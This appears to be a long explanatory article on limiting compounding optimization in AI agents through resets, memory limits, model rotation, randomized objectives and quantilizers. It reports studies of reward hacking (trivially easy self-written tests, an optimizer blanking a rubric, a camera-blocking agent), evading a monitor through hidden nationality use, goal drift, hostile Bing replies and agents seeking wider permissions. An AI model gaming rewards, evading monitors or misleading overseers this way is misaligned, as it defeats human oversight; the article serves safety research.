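# Deliberately breaking cross-step consistency in AI agents as a safety measure

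## How small steps add up, and five ways to interrupt them

An AI agent is a system, today usually a large language model with access to tools, that works on a task through a series of actions. Each action may change very little, but if they all push the same way, the total change can be large, and it can be one that nobody would have approved as a single action. Several proposed safety measures try to stop this build-up by making an agent's actions less consistent with one another over time. Some come from the theory of limited optimization and others from ordinary engineering practice. All assume that an agent will not get very far in one direction if it cannot keep pushing that way.

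### Steps, proxies and Goodhart's law

A step is one action by the agent, followed by a response from the environment or a reward. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study of short-sighted training, also ends a step when the agent receives something it could react to. Writing a long document is therefore a single step if the agent gets no feedback until the document is finished. A reset clears the agent's working state, and an episode is the sequence of steps between two resets.

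Suppose an agent edits the web pages of a company that sells garden furniture. In each step, it changes one thing on a page, waits a day, and counts how many visitors clicked through to the order form. The operator restarts the agent every Monday, so an episode is a week of edits. The company wants customers who buy a bench and are pleased with it, but nobody can measure that in a day, so the agent works to raise clicks. Clicks are a proxy, the measurable objective an agent optimizes in place of what its designers want.

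A proxy usually starts out as a decent guide but tends to stop being one when somebody optimizes for it. This is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who noticed in the 1970s that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once the authorities used them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the law its familiar form, that a measure ceases to be a good measure when it becomes a target. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) applies this version to AI benchmarks.

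Demski and Garrabrant's essay *Embedded Agency* (2019) separates four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law. In the mildest, the proxy is noisy, so choosing the page with the most clicks partly selects for luck. The mechanism that matters most for small steps is "extremal" Goodhart. Within the usual range, more clicks mean more interested customers, but far outside it they may mean that visitors are confused or misled. Weak optimization may not reveal this problem because the agent has not yet moved far enough outside the usual range. The other two mechanisms are a correlation that was never causal and deliberate manipulation of the proxy. Summarizing this research, *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) notes that the gap between proxy and true quality widens with optimization pressure, whatever the optimizer's intent.

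### A hundred mild edits

Suppose an editor at the furniture company approves each change by comparing the new page with yesterday's. On day 3, the agent replaces "in stock" with "only a few left", which is true. On day 12, it shortens the paragraph on delivery charges to one line with a link, and on day 40 it moves the link to the foot of the page. It then enlarges a button, adds a countdown to the end of a sale, and extends the sale. If each edit adds one percent to clicks, a hundred edits multiply them by about 2.7. The page now pushes visitors towards an order form with a delivery charge they have not seen. The editor would have rejected this page if the agent had proposed it on the first day, but the editor only compared each version with the previous one. Comparing with the original page would help somewhat, but after a hundred days the two pages differ in dozens of ways, most of them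 harmless or useful.

Compounding is the build-up of many small improvements on one objective into a large total effect. It depends on cross-step consistency, the degree to which an agent's steps push towards the same objective. Drift grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps when the steps share a tendency, and with the square root of that number when they do not, a contrast *SAHOO* (2026) draws for self-improving systems.

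Neither of the two edits to the delivery notice hides the charge alone, but together they do, which is slightly different from plain accumulation. Farquhar and colleagues use the term multi-step reward hacking for an undesired strategy that earns a high total reward and includes at least two steps that are jointly necessary but individually insufficient. They produced it in a Gemini 1.5 Flash model that first wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were valid and correct, not on how much of the problem they covered. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behavior earns reward, the model learned to write correct tests that were trivially easy to pass, such as tests that all had the same right answer. Its measured reward rose while its code did badly on better tests that the researchers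 had held back.

Compounding can occur even with a careful reviewer. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) modelled agents as programs and studied an automatic gate that accepts or rejects each proposed update. The gate can be completely reliable about the measured score if it considers a finite number of updates and tests them for a bounded time. The researchers constructed a chain of updates in which every accepted step raises the measured score but lowers the true one. This proves that such chains exist, but does not show how often they would occur in practice.

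*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) is a field report on months of running loops in which one language model rewrites another's instructions and keeps a rewrite if the pass rate does not fall. Like the editor's rule, this one compares each version with the one before. In one compliance task, a corrupted label marked a right answer as wrong, and the optimizer deleted correct rules to match the label. Wahi concludes that such a loop optimizes toward the evaluator's errors rather than averaging them out over time.

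One failure in the report did not need many steps, and a measure that acts only between steps would not have prevented it. In an early prototype, the optimizer replaced an entire scoring rubric with a placeholder. The evaluation software could no longer read the judge's ratings, so it used a default of 3 out of 5, and the recorded average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92.

Repeated rounds of optimization also don't always build on each other. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) tested three methods for improving agents over two rounds, with new tasks added before the second. GEPA had fitted the agent so closely to the first tasks that the agent fell below its starting level on the new ones, and Meta Harness stalled. The web agent has the same target every morning, however, which is more favorable to compounding than a changing set of tasks.

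### Limiting optimization within a step

One answer to Goodhart's law is to optimize less. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) formalizes this idea. In the paper's model, a sufficiently capable agent that pursues a fixed objective about outcomes tends to cause catastrophe, while simple or random behavior is safe. Limiting the agent's capability to the right level between these extremes produces valuable results.

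Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, ask how closely an agent's values must match human ones before unlimited optimization becomes safe. In a finite world where people rate no state as perfect, optimization can be catastrophic even if the agent's values differ from human ones on only a single state. In their example, a railway junction has four possible settings, and the agent agrees with people about three of them but gives the highest value to the fourth, which makes two trains collide. This is a worst case. The theorem shows that some proxy that matches human values this closely is catastrophic, but a typical one may not be. Cross and colleagues take the result as a reason to build agents that limit optimization, such as the quantilizer.

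Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), introduced the quantilizer in a 2016 workshop paper. A quantilizer picks at random from the top fraction *q* of a trusted distribution of actions, instead of taking the best action. For the furniture company, the trusted distribution might be the edits its own staff would make, each weighted by how likely they are to make it. The quantilizer ranks these edits by expected clicks, discards all but the top tenth (if *q* is 0.1), and picks one of the remaining edits with probability proportional to its weight. If *q* is 1, it imitates the staff. As *q* approaches zero, it behaves more like an agent that always picks the highest-scoring edit the staff might conceivably make.

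The safety guarantee follows from the arithmetic of the draw. The surviving actions had a combined probability of *q* under the trusted distribution *D*. To make their probabilities add up to one again, the quantilizer divides each by *q*. So for any action *a*, its new probability *Q*(*a*) satisfies

*Q*(*a*) ≤ *D*(*a*) / *q*

and no action becomes more than 1/*q* times likelier than it was. (At the edge of the top fraction an action may survive only in part, which makes its probability smaller still.) If one staff edit in ten thousand is seriously misleading, a 0.1-quantilizer makes such an edit at most once in a thousand draws, even if every misleading edit ranks near the top for clicks. A maximizer might make one every time. The same factor limits expected harm, as MIRI's *New paper* (2015), the announcement of Taylor's work, explains: relying on a 0.1-quantilizer costs at most ten times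 as much, in expectation, as relying on the trusted distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most a hundred times. Nobody has to know in advance which actions are the bad ones.

Someone has to supply the trusted distribution, and *Embedded Agency* raises the question of where it would come from. The forum LessWrong describes the quantilizer as more a theoretical tool than a practical design, but Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, trained approximate versions on human demonstrations of three simulated tasks. Ordinary optimizers gamed the proxy in all three, and the quantilizers outperformed them on the true score. Compared with plain imitation of the demonstrations, the quantilizers scored substantially better in one task, at *q* = 0.01, and somewhat worse in the other two. Carey also shows that the guarantee on overall performance needs a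 limit on how far the proxy can underrate an action. Without that limit, the demonstrations may look acceptable only because a few excellent actions offset some terrible ones, and the quantilizer may keep the terrible ones.

The more serious gap for the furniture company is that the bound covers only one draw. Each of the hundred edits may be one that the staff could well have made, even though they would never have designed the finished page. Taylor's own analysis found that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Mildness may also fail to last. According to *Embedded Agency*, a quantilizing agent has no special reason to preserve its method when it improves itself or builds another agent. The Alignment Forum's entry *soft optimizer* raises a similar worry that an agent that settles for a good-enough result may build a maximizer. MIRI replies that a quantilizer will avoid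 handing its decisions to a maximizer if doing so would be bizarre under the trusted distribution, but this doesn't address a series of a hundred edits that are each normal.

### Where an objective can reside

For many steps to push in the same direction, something must keep that direction constant from one step to the next. A consistent objective can reside in any of six places.

- **The model's weights**, the numbers that training sets. A model with a trained habit of chasing clicks brings it to every episode.
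- **Its instructions**, the standing text that the operator supplies at the start of each episode.
- **Its context**, the text the model can read during the current episode, including its own earlier reasoning.
- **Its persistent memory**, a store provided by the operator that survives resets and is available to later sessions.
- **The environment.** Web pages, file names and click statistics all hold traces of earlier steps. Information about the past that an agent can read there is external memory, whether or not anyone meant it to be stored.
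- **A written plan.** It may sit in the context, in memory or in a file, but it needs an entry of its own because it spells out steps that have not happened yet.

Wahi's system shows that some of these places matter little when others remain. The components that diagnosed failures and drafted changes kept no memory between iterations. Improvements still accumulated, as Wahi intended, because the instructions being revised and a scorecard of past results carried over. Within an iteration, the component that drafted changes kept its conversation while it retried a rejected draft, and Wahi identifies this as a way for the loop to converge on whatever the grader will accept.

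Five measures interrupt the continuity at different points. Resetting the agent between episodes clears its working state at set times. Limiting its memory reduces how much of the past it can see within an episode or retrieve from earlier ones. Model rotation assigns successive steps or episodes of a task to different models, so that a tendency found in only one of them does not run through the whole task. Randomizing the objective means that the operator chooses it at random and does so again at set intervals, for example clicks one week and completed orders the next. Separating planning from execution splits the agent into a planner that proposes a course of action and an executor that carries out its parts.

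| Measure | Where it acts | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Resetting between episodes | Context | Weights, instructions, persistent memory, environment, any saved plan |
| Limiting memory | Context, persistent memory | Weights, instructions, environment, any plan saved elsewhere |
| Model rotation | Weights | Instructions, environment, and any context, memory or plan passed to the next model |
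| Randomized objective | Instructions, or weights if the draws take place during training | Context, persistent memory, environment, plans made under earlier draws |
| Separating planning from execution | The written plan, and what each component has in its context | Weights, standing instructions, persistent memory, environment |

The right-hand column lists the environment in every row. Even a different model with an empty memory opens the page the previous model left, with the delivery link already at the bottom, and edits from there.

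### Being able to carry a goal, and having a reason to

An agent's ability to carry a goal across steps is easy to confuse with its having a reason to do so. The web agent can carry a goal from day 12 to day 40 if it can learn on day 40 what the day 12 edit was for. It has a reason to if, on day 12, it stands to gain from what happens on day 40.

Farquhar and colleagues change an agent's incentives without reducing its abilities. In ordinary reinforcement learning, rewards from later steps influence the training of the present action, and the number of future steps that count is called the optimization horizon. Their method trains each action only on its immediate reward plus an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. They prove that an agent trained this way has an incentive to influence its present reward, including the overseer's approval, but not later states or rewards.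 The agent may know exactly how to prepare a trick for day 40, but its training does not reward it for doing so. They add that if developers have instilled a "character" in the model, that character may still give it a reason to do so.

Resets and memory limits can keep a model from knowing about its earlier steps, but they don't change its goals. A model whose weights favor getting the most clicks over a whole year still has reason to take early steps that will raise clicks later, but on Monday morning it may not know that it has already taken any.

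Small steps can compound even if the agent has neither the ability nor a reason to coordinate them. An agent that forgets everything overnight and doesn't care about tomorrow will still raise clicks every day, because the operator gives it the same proxy each morning. Forgetfulness and a short horizon make a deliberate sequence like the two delivery edits less likely, but they do much less to prevent a hundred edits that each raise clicks on the day they are made. Preventing those would require changing the proxy or the model's leanings between steps.

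Even that may leave the agent some reason to prepare. *Embedded Agency* points out that an agent's future self is part of its present self's environment, and an agent can have reasons to shape its environment without knowing what comes next. A convergent subgoal is an intermediate aim, such as keeping options open, that serves many different final objectives. MIRI's announcement gives the example of control over resources. For the web agent, it might be permission to edit more of the company's pages, which would be worth getting on Monday whether Tuesday's objective is clicks, orders or newsletter subscriptions.

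## How much optimization remains when steps disagree

None of the five measures makes an agent's steps completely random. A web agent whose objective changes every week still edits the same pages, and some edits help with several objectives. How much the agent achieves depends on how much its steps still agree. The calculations below use invented numbers to illustrate the size of the effect, and their assumptions may not hold for a real agent.

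### Steps that partly cancel

Suppose each edit moves the page by one unit along a line, either towards more clicks or away from them. The direction of each step is independent of the others, nothing limits how far the page can move, and nobody pushes it back. If a hundred steps all go the same way, the page ends up 100 units from its starting point. If a coin toss decides each direction, most of the steps cancel and the typical distance is 10, the square root of 100. (Typical distance here means the root mean square over many trials.)

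Now give each step a 60% chance of going towards more clicks. On average, 60 steps go forward and 40 go back, a drift of 20 units. Individual trials vary around that average with a standard deviation, or spread, of about 9.8. For *n* steps, each with a probability *a* of going towards more clicks,

drift = (2*a* − 1) × *n*

spread = 2 × √(*a* × (1 − *a*) × *n*)

After ten steps the drift is 2 and the spread is about 3, so an editor watching the page could easily attribute the movement to chance. After 10,000 steps the drift is 2,000 and the spread is 98.

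A weaker tendency takes longer to show. If only 51% of steps go towards more clicks, the drift after a hundred steps is 2 units, well below the spread of 10. The drift equals the spread after about 2,500 steps and is twice as large by 10,000. If the tendency is ten times weaker, the drift takes roughly a hundred times longer to match the spread. That delay may be enough for the operator of a short task, but in a task that never ends the drift still grows without limit.

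The coin-toss model also overstates what these measures could achieve, because a new objective is rarely the exact opposite of the old one. Suppose fifty steps raise clicks and fifty raise newsletter subscriptions, and neither objective affects the other. No step undoes another, so the page ends up 50 units along each of two perpendicular axes, about 71 units from its starting point.

The typical distance also depends on how often the direction changes. If the direction is random but stays the same throughout each ten-step episode, a hundred steps amount to ten random moves of 10 units each. The typical distance is about 32 units, compared with 10 when every step has its own coin toss.

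### A changing objective and a quantilizer

In the random walk, the direction of each step is given. A quantilizer makes it possible to calculate how much a changing objective weakens the selection of each step. Suppose the web agent makes ten edits, each time picking from the top tenth of the edits its staff might make (*q* = 0.1). At each step, there is a 5% chance that the staff would make an edit that hides the delivery charge a little more. Assume that the steps are independent, that the agent ranks edits only by their immediate effect, and that the edits hiding the charge are either all inside the top tenth or all outside it.

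If the objective is clicks at every step, and these edits always rank in the top tenth for clicks, their probability rises from 5% to 50% at each step. The staff would make ten such edits in a row about once in ten trillion attempts, while the quantilizer would do so about once in a thousand. The total increase is a factor of 10¹⁰, because each of the ten steps multiplies the probability by ten.

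Suppose the operator now draws a new objective before every step, from a pool in which a share *p* = 0.2 favor such edits. One time in five, the edit is in the top tenth (*q* = 0.1) and becomes ten times as likely. The rest of the time, the quantilizer discards it. On average the edit is *p*/*q* = 2 times as likely as it would be with the staff, and ten such edits in a row are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as likely.

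If the operator draws the objective once and keeps it for all ten steps, the expected amplification is 0.2 × 10¹⁰, or two billion. Of every five companies that do this, on average four draw an objective that rules out the sequence, and one gets the full amplification of 10¹⁰.

For *n* steps and *m* independent draws of the objective, the expected amplification is *p*ᵐ/*q*ⁿ. The numbers above give the following values for different numbers of draws.

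| Draws of the objective in ten steps | Expected amplification of the ten-edit sequence |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000,000,000 |
| 2 | 400,000,000 |
| 5 | 3,200,000 |
| 10 | 1,024 |

Each extra draw divides the total by five, but each extra step multiplies it by ten. Even with a draw at every step, the total grows as long as *p* is larger than *q*.

If *p* equals *q*, the two effects cancel and the edit is exactly as common as it would be with the staff. If this is true of every possible edit, and the operator draws a new objective at every step, the agent's behavior returns to the trusted distribution. The company is then as safe as it was with its staff, but it gains nothing from optimizing.

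Some edits must also have *p* at least as large as *q*. The quantilizer keeps a tenth of the trusted distribution whatever the objective, so an edit is in the top tenth for a tenth of the objectives on average, weighting edits by how often the staff would make them. Random objectives therefore make some edits rarer and others more common, depending on how many objectives favor them. Repairing a broken order form helps with nearly every objective, so it keeps almost all of its amplification, as the company would want. Convergent subgoals, such as getting permission to edit more pages, keep almost all of their amplification for the same reason.

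### Likely steps, unlikely sequences

With a fixed objective, the ten-edit sequence became ten billion times more likely, even though the quantilizer's guarantee held at every draw. A long-standing objection to quantilizers is that individually likely actions can make up a very unlikely policy. Choosing 100 edits that each rank in the top one percent is much stronger selection than choosing a single 100-edit plan from the top one percent of plans.

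How much this matters depends on the kind of harm. If each edit does its own damage and the damage adds up, the expected total over ten steps is at most ten times what the staff would cause, because each edit's expected damage is at most ten times as large. A series of flattering product photographs might cause this kind of harm. The factor of 10¹⁰ applies to harm that appears only when all ten edits are in place. The two edits that together hid the delivery charge are a smaller example. Even the tenfold limit assumes that the staff remain a safe guide throughout, but after several selected edits, the page may be one that they would never have produced and have no experience of editing.

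An operator could limit the total amplification by selecting less strongly at each step. To keep it to a factor of 10 over ten edits, each draw would have to keep the top 79% of edits and discard only the worst fifth. Over a hundred edits, each draw would have to keep the top 98%. A more sophisticated rule for the single draw would not help, since MIRI reports that quantilizing is already optimal among strategies that limit expected cost in this way.

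The agent could instead quantilize over whole sequences, ranking complete ten-edit plans by expected clicks and drawing one from the top tenth. The guarantee would then cover the finished page, and the sequence the staff would produce once in ten trillion attempts would come up at most once in a trillion. But somebody would have to supply a trusted distribution over complete plans, and the agent would have to commit to a plan, or at least to a rule for choosing its edits, before it saw how any visitor responded.

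A mathematical extension of quantilizers to many-step tasks applies the limit to states instead of actions. It compares how often the agent reaches each possible state with how often a trusted policy would, and subtracts a penalty proportional to the largest ratio between the two. If the staff would hardly ever arrive at a page that hides the delivery charge, reaching it carries a large penalty, even if every edit along the way is ordinary. The extension assumes that hidden harms belong to particular states and add up over time. An algorithm can find the best policy efficiently if the states form a known, finite list, but a company has no such list for its web pages and no record of how often its staff would arrive at each version.

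### How well agents keep to an objective

These calculations don't show how consistent agents are without interference. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) studied goal drift, an agent's tendency to move away from its assigned objective. Each agent managed a simulated investment fund, one quarter at a time, with instructions either to maximize profits or to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. The more profitable stocks were also the more polluting ones, so the agent could not serve both objectives at once.

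In one test, the agent received news articles and emails from the fund's stakeholders over 30 quarters that favored the other objective but never directly told it to change. The drift score measures how far the share of its budget that the agent invested as instructed fell below the share in an undisturbed run, so a fall from 80% to 60% scores 0.2. The researchers tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, with 20 runs in each condition. When the instructions simply stated the objective, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for low emissions. Telling the agents that the stated objective was their "one and only goal" removed most of the drift.

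In a harder test, the agent first pursued profit for 2 to 64 quarters, as a means of reducing emissions later, and then had to return to its main objective. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs. But in the hardest version, with 64 quarters of profit-seeking and continued pressure from emails, it failed to sell many of the polluting stocks it already held, and its score for this kind of inaction was 0.72. All the agents were generally worse at undoing earlier purchases than at making the right new ones.

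The agents most likely drifted because they copied what they had done before. Nearly all of them drifted much less when the researchers filled the early part of the context with a repeated token, which kept the instructions just as distant but gave no examples of profit-seeking. When the researchers emptied the context but left the portfolio intact, drift no longer increased with the length of the profit-seeking phase. When they replaced the agent's earlier responses with nonsense, longer stretches of nonsense led to more drift. Arike and colleagues treat this last test as only suggestive, since most of its correlations with the original drift scores were not statistically significant.

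If this explanation is right, an agent can drift from its goal while remaining consistent from one step to the next. An agent that keeps buying polluting stocks because it has bought them for 32 quarters is highly consistent, but it has switched from following its instructions to following its context. An operator would therefore be wrong to conclude from high drift scores that small steps cannot add up.

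Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the investment test with newer models: GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the last two with and without extended reasoning. Apart from minor fluctuations, none of them drifted in 30 quarters of pressure, while GPT-4o mini, included for comparison, still drifted.

The researchers then gave the newer models the record of a 30-quarter run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted, and had them manage the fund for ten more quarters. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift and generally increased it. The reasoning versions of Gemini and Claude usually identified the correct objective but had trouble acting on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently recovered, and GPT-5-mini did so only when its instructions stated that the whole budget, including stocks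 already held, had to serve the objective. Each model's ten runs all continued the same record, so the results may partly reflect peculiarities of that record.

In another version, the inherited record included a change of objective after 32 quarters, and only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to zero drift. Most of the others invested new money correctly but did not sell what GPT-4o mini had bought. These models recovered better in a simulated emergency room, where they had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones while messages and patient deaths pushed them to treat the most severely ill first. Only Qwen3-235B still drifted noticeably after inheriting a record of drift under this pressure. Menon and colleagues suggest that the models may have recovered better because the task is simpler and amounts to sorting a queue.

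### Errors that vary from one attempt to the next

An agent can also fail without moving towards any particular objective. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same task many times, usually at least 30, and divided their average error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error in the model's average answer, and variance is the scatter of its individual answers around that average. Hägele and colleagues define error-incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance. It ranges from 0, when the model always picks the same wrong answer, to 1, when its mistakes have no common direction and all of the error is variance.

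The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on multiple-choice questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. Error-incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. Harder tasks take longer, which might have explained the result, so they also compared attempts at the same task. Longer attempts were considerably more incoherent than shorter ones, although their average success was similar.

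In the Qwen3 family, error-incoherence fell with model size on easy questions but tended to rise on the hardest ones, though that trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate, step by step, an optimizer looking for the lowest point of a mathematical function. Increasing the size of these models reduced bias much faster than variance, meaning they learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently.

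In the random walk, by contrast, variance makes up a smaller share of the error as the number of steps grows. If the company wants its page to stay where it is, drift corresponds to bias and spread to the square root of variance. With a 60% tendency, variance accounts for 19% of the squared error after 100 steps and only 0.2% after 10,000. A fixed tendency with independent steps is therefore a poor model of the agents in the study. Perhaps an accidental choice early in an attempt shapes later ones, so that separate attempts diverge faster than they would if steps were independent. Hägele and colleagues did not test any mechanism, but they note that variance typically accumulates over a series of actions unless something corrects it. Copying earlier actions, as the investment agents seemed to do, would add to this accumulation.

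Error-incoherence compares separate attempts at a task, whereas cross-step consistency concerns the steps within one attempt. High error-incoherence therefore does not necessarily mean that an agent's steps cancel, so it may offer little reassurance about compounding. A web agent might hide the delivery charge in one attempt and fill the page with countdowns in another. Its errors would vary greatly between attempts but could still build up steadily within each.

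The tasks in the study also had clear right answers, and Hägele and colleagues believe that the models' training objectives matched the tasks reasonably well. Where the training objective is a poor proxy for the intended goal, they worry that the mismatch will account for most of the error as models become more capable and other errors shrink. An agent trained to maximize clicks has this problem whether it behaves consistently or erratically.

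Averaging several attempts does the opposite of breaking consistency. When Hägele and colleagues averaged up to 32 of o4-mini's answers to each science question, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, and bias stayed the same. An operator who averaged answers for reliability would reduce the disagreement between them and keep their shared tendency. Averaging is harder to use for actions in the world, because the operator usually cannot restore the original situation and let the agent try again.

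### The disadvantage of steadier agents

Companies have good reason to want agents that resist drift, especially for long tasks, in which errors multiply. But Menon and colleagues point out that agents' inability to pursue an objective steadily over a long context currently limits the risk of deception and manipulation, and a more drift-resistant agent would not have this limitation. Arike and colleagues similarly note that models that covertly pursue objectives their developers did not intend become much more dangerous if they can do so coherently over a long period. The difference between GPT-4o mini and the newer models suggests that ordinary progress is already reducing this accidental protection, at least for objectives stated in the instructions. Neither study tested objectives a model had acquired in training.

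Menon and colleagues add that steadier agents may also be less willing to accept correction. One of their experiments gives some evidence against this. They had each model pursue profit for 15 quarters, then changed the objective in its original instructions to low emissions, leaving the rest of the context unchanged. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini, which had been the steadiest under pressure, switched to the new objective at once. Qwen3-235B, which had inherited GPT-4o mini's drift, consistently kept investing for profit.

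## Resetting the agent between episodes

Resetting an agent clears its working state, so it can no longer see its earlier actions. If the agent drifts because it copies those actions, a reset should reduce the drift. This is the easiest of the five measures to apply, because a language model retains nothing between conversations unless someone stores the information and feeds it back.

### What a restart clears

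Suppose the web agent stops on Sunday night and starts again on Monday morning. The operator's software discards the context, which held the week's edits, the agent's reasoning about them and any plan it had written there. A thorough reset also deletes working files, such as draft pages and a spreadsheet of test results. The software then loads the same model, gives it the same instructions and shows it the website as it was on Sunday.

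A reset doesn't change the weights, because only training does. The agent still has instructions to get more clicks, and last week's edits are still on the pages. The operator has to decide which files count as working state and which belong to the environment, and this is easy to get wrong. Deleting a temporary folder removes the drafts in it, but comments in a page's source code remain, and the agent can recover much of what the reset removed by reading them.

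The restarted agent has no memory of trying to raise clicks, but it reads the same instructions, looks at a similar page and works out again what would raise them. Because its weights are also the same, it tends to reach similar conclusions. Two copies that start separately therefore tend to agree without exchanging a message, though only loosely, since language models usually choose their words partly at random. Monday's copy may even finish something that last week's copy left half done. For example, if the delivery paragraph is already down to one line with a link, a model inclined to tidy that line away will move it to the foot of the page, whoever shortened the paragraph.

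A reset therefore removes progress and plans more reliably than it removes a goal. How much resetting slows compounding depends on where the agent's tendency comes from. If the 60% tendency in the random walk comes from the weights and instructions, resetting after every tenth step leaves the drift over a hundred steps unchanged at 20 units. If the agent has no built-in tendency but picks a random direction at the start and then repeats it, the same resets cut the typical distance from 100 units to about 32. The test with an emptied context suggests that the investment agents were closer to the second case.

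A reset is less likely to interrupt a plan that spans several episodes when the model is more predictable, because each new copy is more likely to continue the plan. If each copy has an 80% chance of continuing it, the plan survives five resets about a third of the time. If the chance is 99%, it survives 95% of the time.

### Bing's five-turn limit

In February 2023, Microsoft applied a reset of this kind to the chatbot in its Bing search engine, which it was then testing with early users. Its announcement, *The new Bing & Edge*, set a limit of five turns per session and 50 per day, where a turn was one question and one reply. After the fifth turn, the user had to start a new topic, and the software cleared the context. Microsoft said that very long sessions could confuse the model.

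According to Search Engine Journal, Bing could become repetitive and give unhelpful answers in sessions of 15 or more questions. TweakTown's *Microsoft slaps limitations on Bing Chat after AI produces concerning answers* describes a conversation in which the chatbot, after enough questions, called the user an enemy and asked them to stop talking to it. In another, it said it was perfect and never wrong.

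Resets suit faults that grow within a conversation. Microsoft's five-turn limit could prevent the hostility without the company knowing what in the model caused it, as long as the hostility took more than five turns to develop. Microsoft expected the limit to inconvenience few people, because the vast majority found their answer within five turns and only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages.

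Users still objected, and within days Microsoft raised Bing's chat limits to six turns per session and 60 per day and said it intended to bring back longer chats (Windows Central, *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further*). By June 1 the limits were 30 and 300 (Okemwa, 2023, *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30*). Microsoft later renamed the chatbot Copilot and dropped the daily limit for free users (MSPoweruser, *Microsoft lifts free Copilot daily limit*). It removed the limits on the number and length of chats for business customers with a license.

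Microsoft also began to carry information across sessions. In May 2023, it announced that it was moving from single-use sessions to chat history and persistent chats. In September, it let Bing use past chats to inform new answers unless the user turned the feature off. For example, if someone had used Bing to follow a soccer team and was now planning a trip, Bing might tell them that the team was playing at their destination. Seven months earlier, Microsoft had been clearing the context after five turns. An operator who wants to keep resets for safety would face the same demand for continuity.

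### Rewarding only the present step

Resets limit what an agent can know about its past. They don't shorten its optimization horizon, which affects its reasons to influence the future. If developers trained a model on clicks summed over a year and cleared its context every Sunday, training would still strengthen edits that increase clicks after the reset. Developers could also shorten the horizon without using resets, by giving an agent a full record of its past and rewarding each edit only for that day's clicks.

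The two often go together in practice, because reinforcement learning commonly adds up rewards only to the end of an episode. They are still separate choices, and Farquhar and colleagues change only the second. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent in state *s*ᵢ learns to choose the action *a*ᵢ that maximizes

*r*(*s*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ) + E[*γ* *r*(*s*ᵢ₊₁, *a*ᵢ₊₁) + *γ*² *r*(*s*ᵢ₊₂, *a*ᵢ₊₂) + …]

Here *r* is the reward for a step, E means the expected value, and *γ* is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A myopic agent maximizes only the first term, *r*(*s*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ), which is the same as setting *γ* to 0. MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, adds an overseer's estimate *A* of how much the action will help later:

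*r*(*s*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ) + *A*(*s*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ)

In an example with invented numbers, the three objectives lead the web agent to make three different edits. Suppose *γ* is 0.9 and only today and tomorrow matter. Moving the delivery link loses a few clicks today but sets up a trick that gains many tomorrow. The editor, who acts as overseer, sees no use in moving the link but expects a working search box to help.

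| Edit | Reward today | Reward tomorrow | Approval | Ordinary total | Myopic total | MONA total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarge the order button | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Move the delivery link | −1 | 10 | 0 | 8 | −1 | −1 |
| Repair the search box | −1 | 6 | 5 | 4.4 | −1 | 4 |

Ordinary training favors the trick, myopic training favors the bigger button, and MONA favors the repair. If the editor mistook the moved link for useful tidying and gave it an approval of 6, moving the link would total 5 and win under MONA too. The agent therefore still has an incentive to mislead the editor about today's edit.

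The overseer has to base approval on what they expect from an action, without observing what it led to. Approval can come from written rules, human ratings or a model of those ratings. Farquhar and colleagues also suggest slow and expensive sources, such as prediction markets and research projects, since the overseer only has to supply approval during training.

### Three tests of MONA

In each of their experiments, Farquhar and colleagues gave ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA the same rewards. In the first, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests and then code to pass them. Ordinary training credited the tests with both the score another language model gave them and the reward the code later earned, while MONA credited each step only with its own reward. Gemini was already good at such problems, so the researchers told it that it was a bad programmer who should write incorrect solutions, to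 leave room for training to improve it.

Over ten runs of each method, models trained with MONA earned less measured reward but wrote better code, as judged by held-out tests. Models in both groups tried writing trivially easy tests at some point during training. The MONA models did not make a habit of it, because easy tests earned no extra reward in the step when they were written.

The loan task also had two steps. The model summarized a simulated loan application, leaving out the applicant's nationality, and then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any discussion of nationality. After ordinary training, the decisions still depended on nationality, and the monitor rarely penalized the model. After MONA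 training, they did not, and the model scored about as well as it could without that information. As a check, the researchers changed only the nationality in each application, and the ordinarily trained model's score fell sharply while the MONA model's stayed about the same.

The third experiment, Camera Dropbox, allowed longer episodes. A simple agent moves around a small grid, earns one point for each box it pushes into a hole, and loses 0.01 points for every step. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, so the agent should deliver one box and stop. But if it first blocks the camera with a box, it can put both boxes in the hole.

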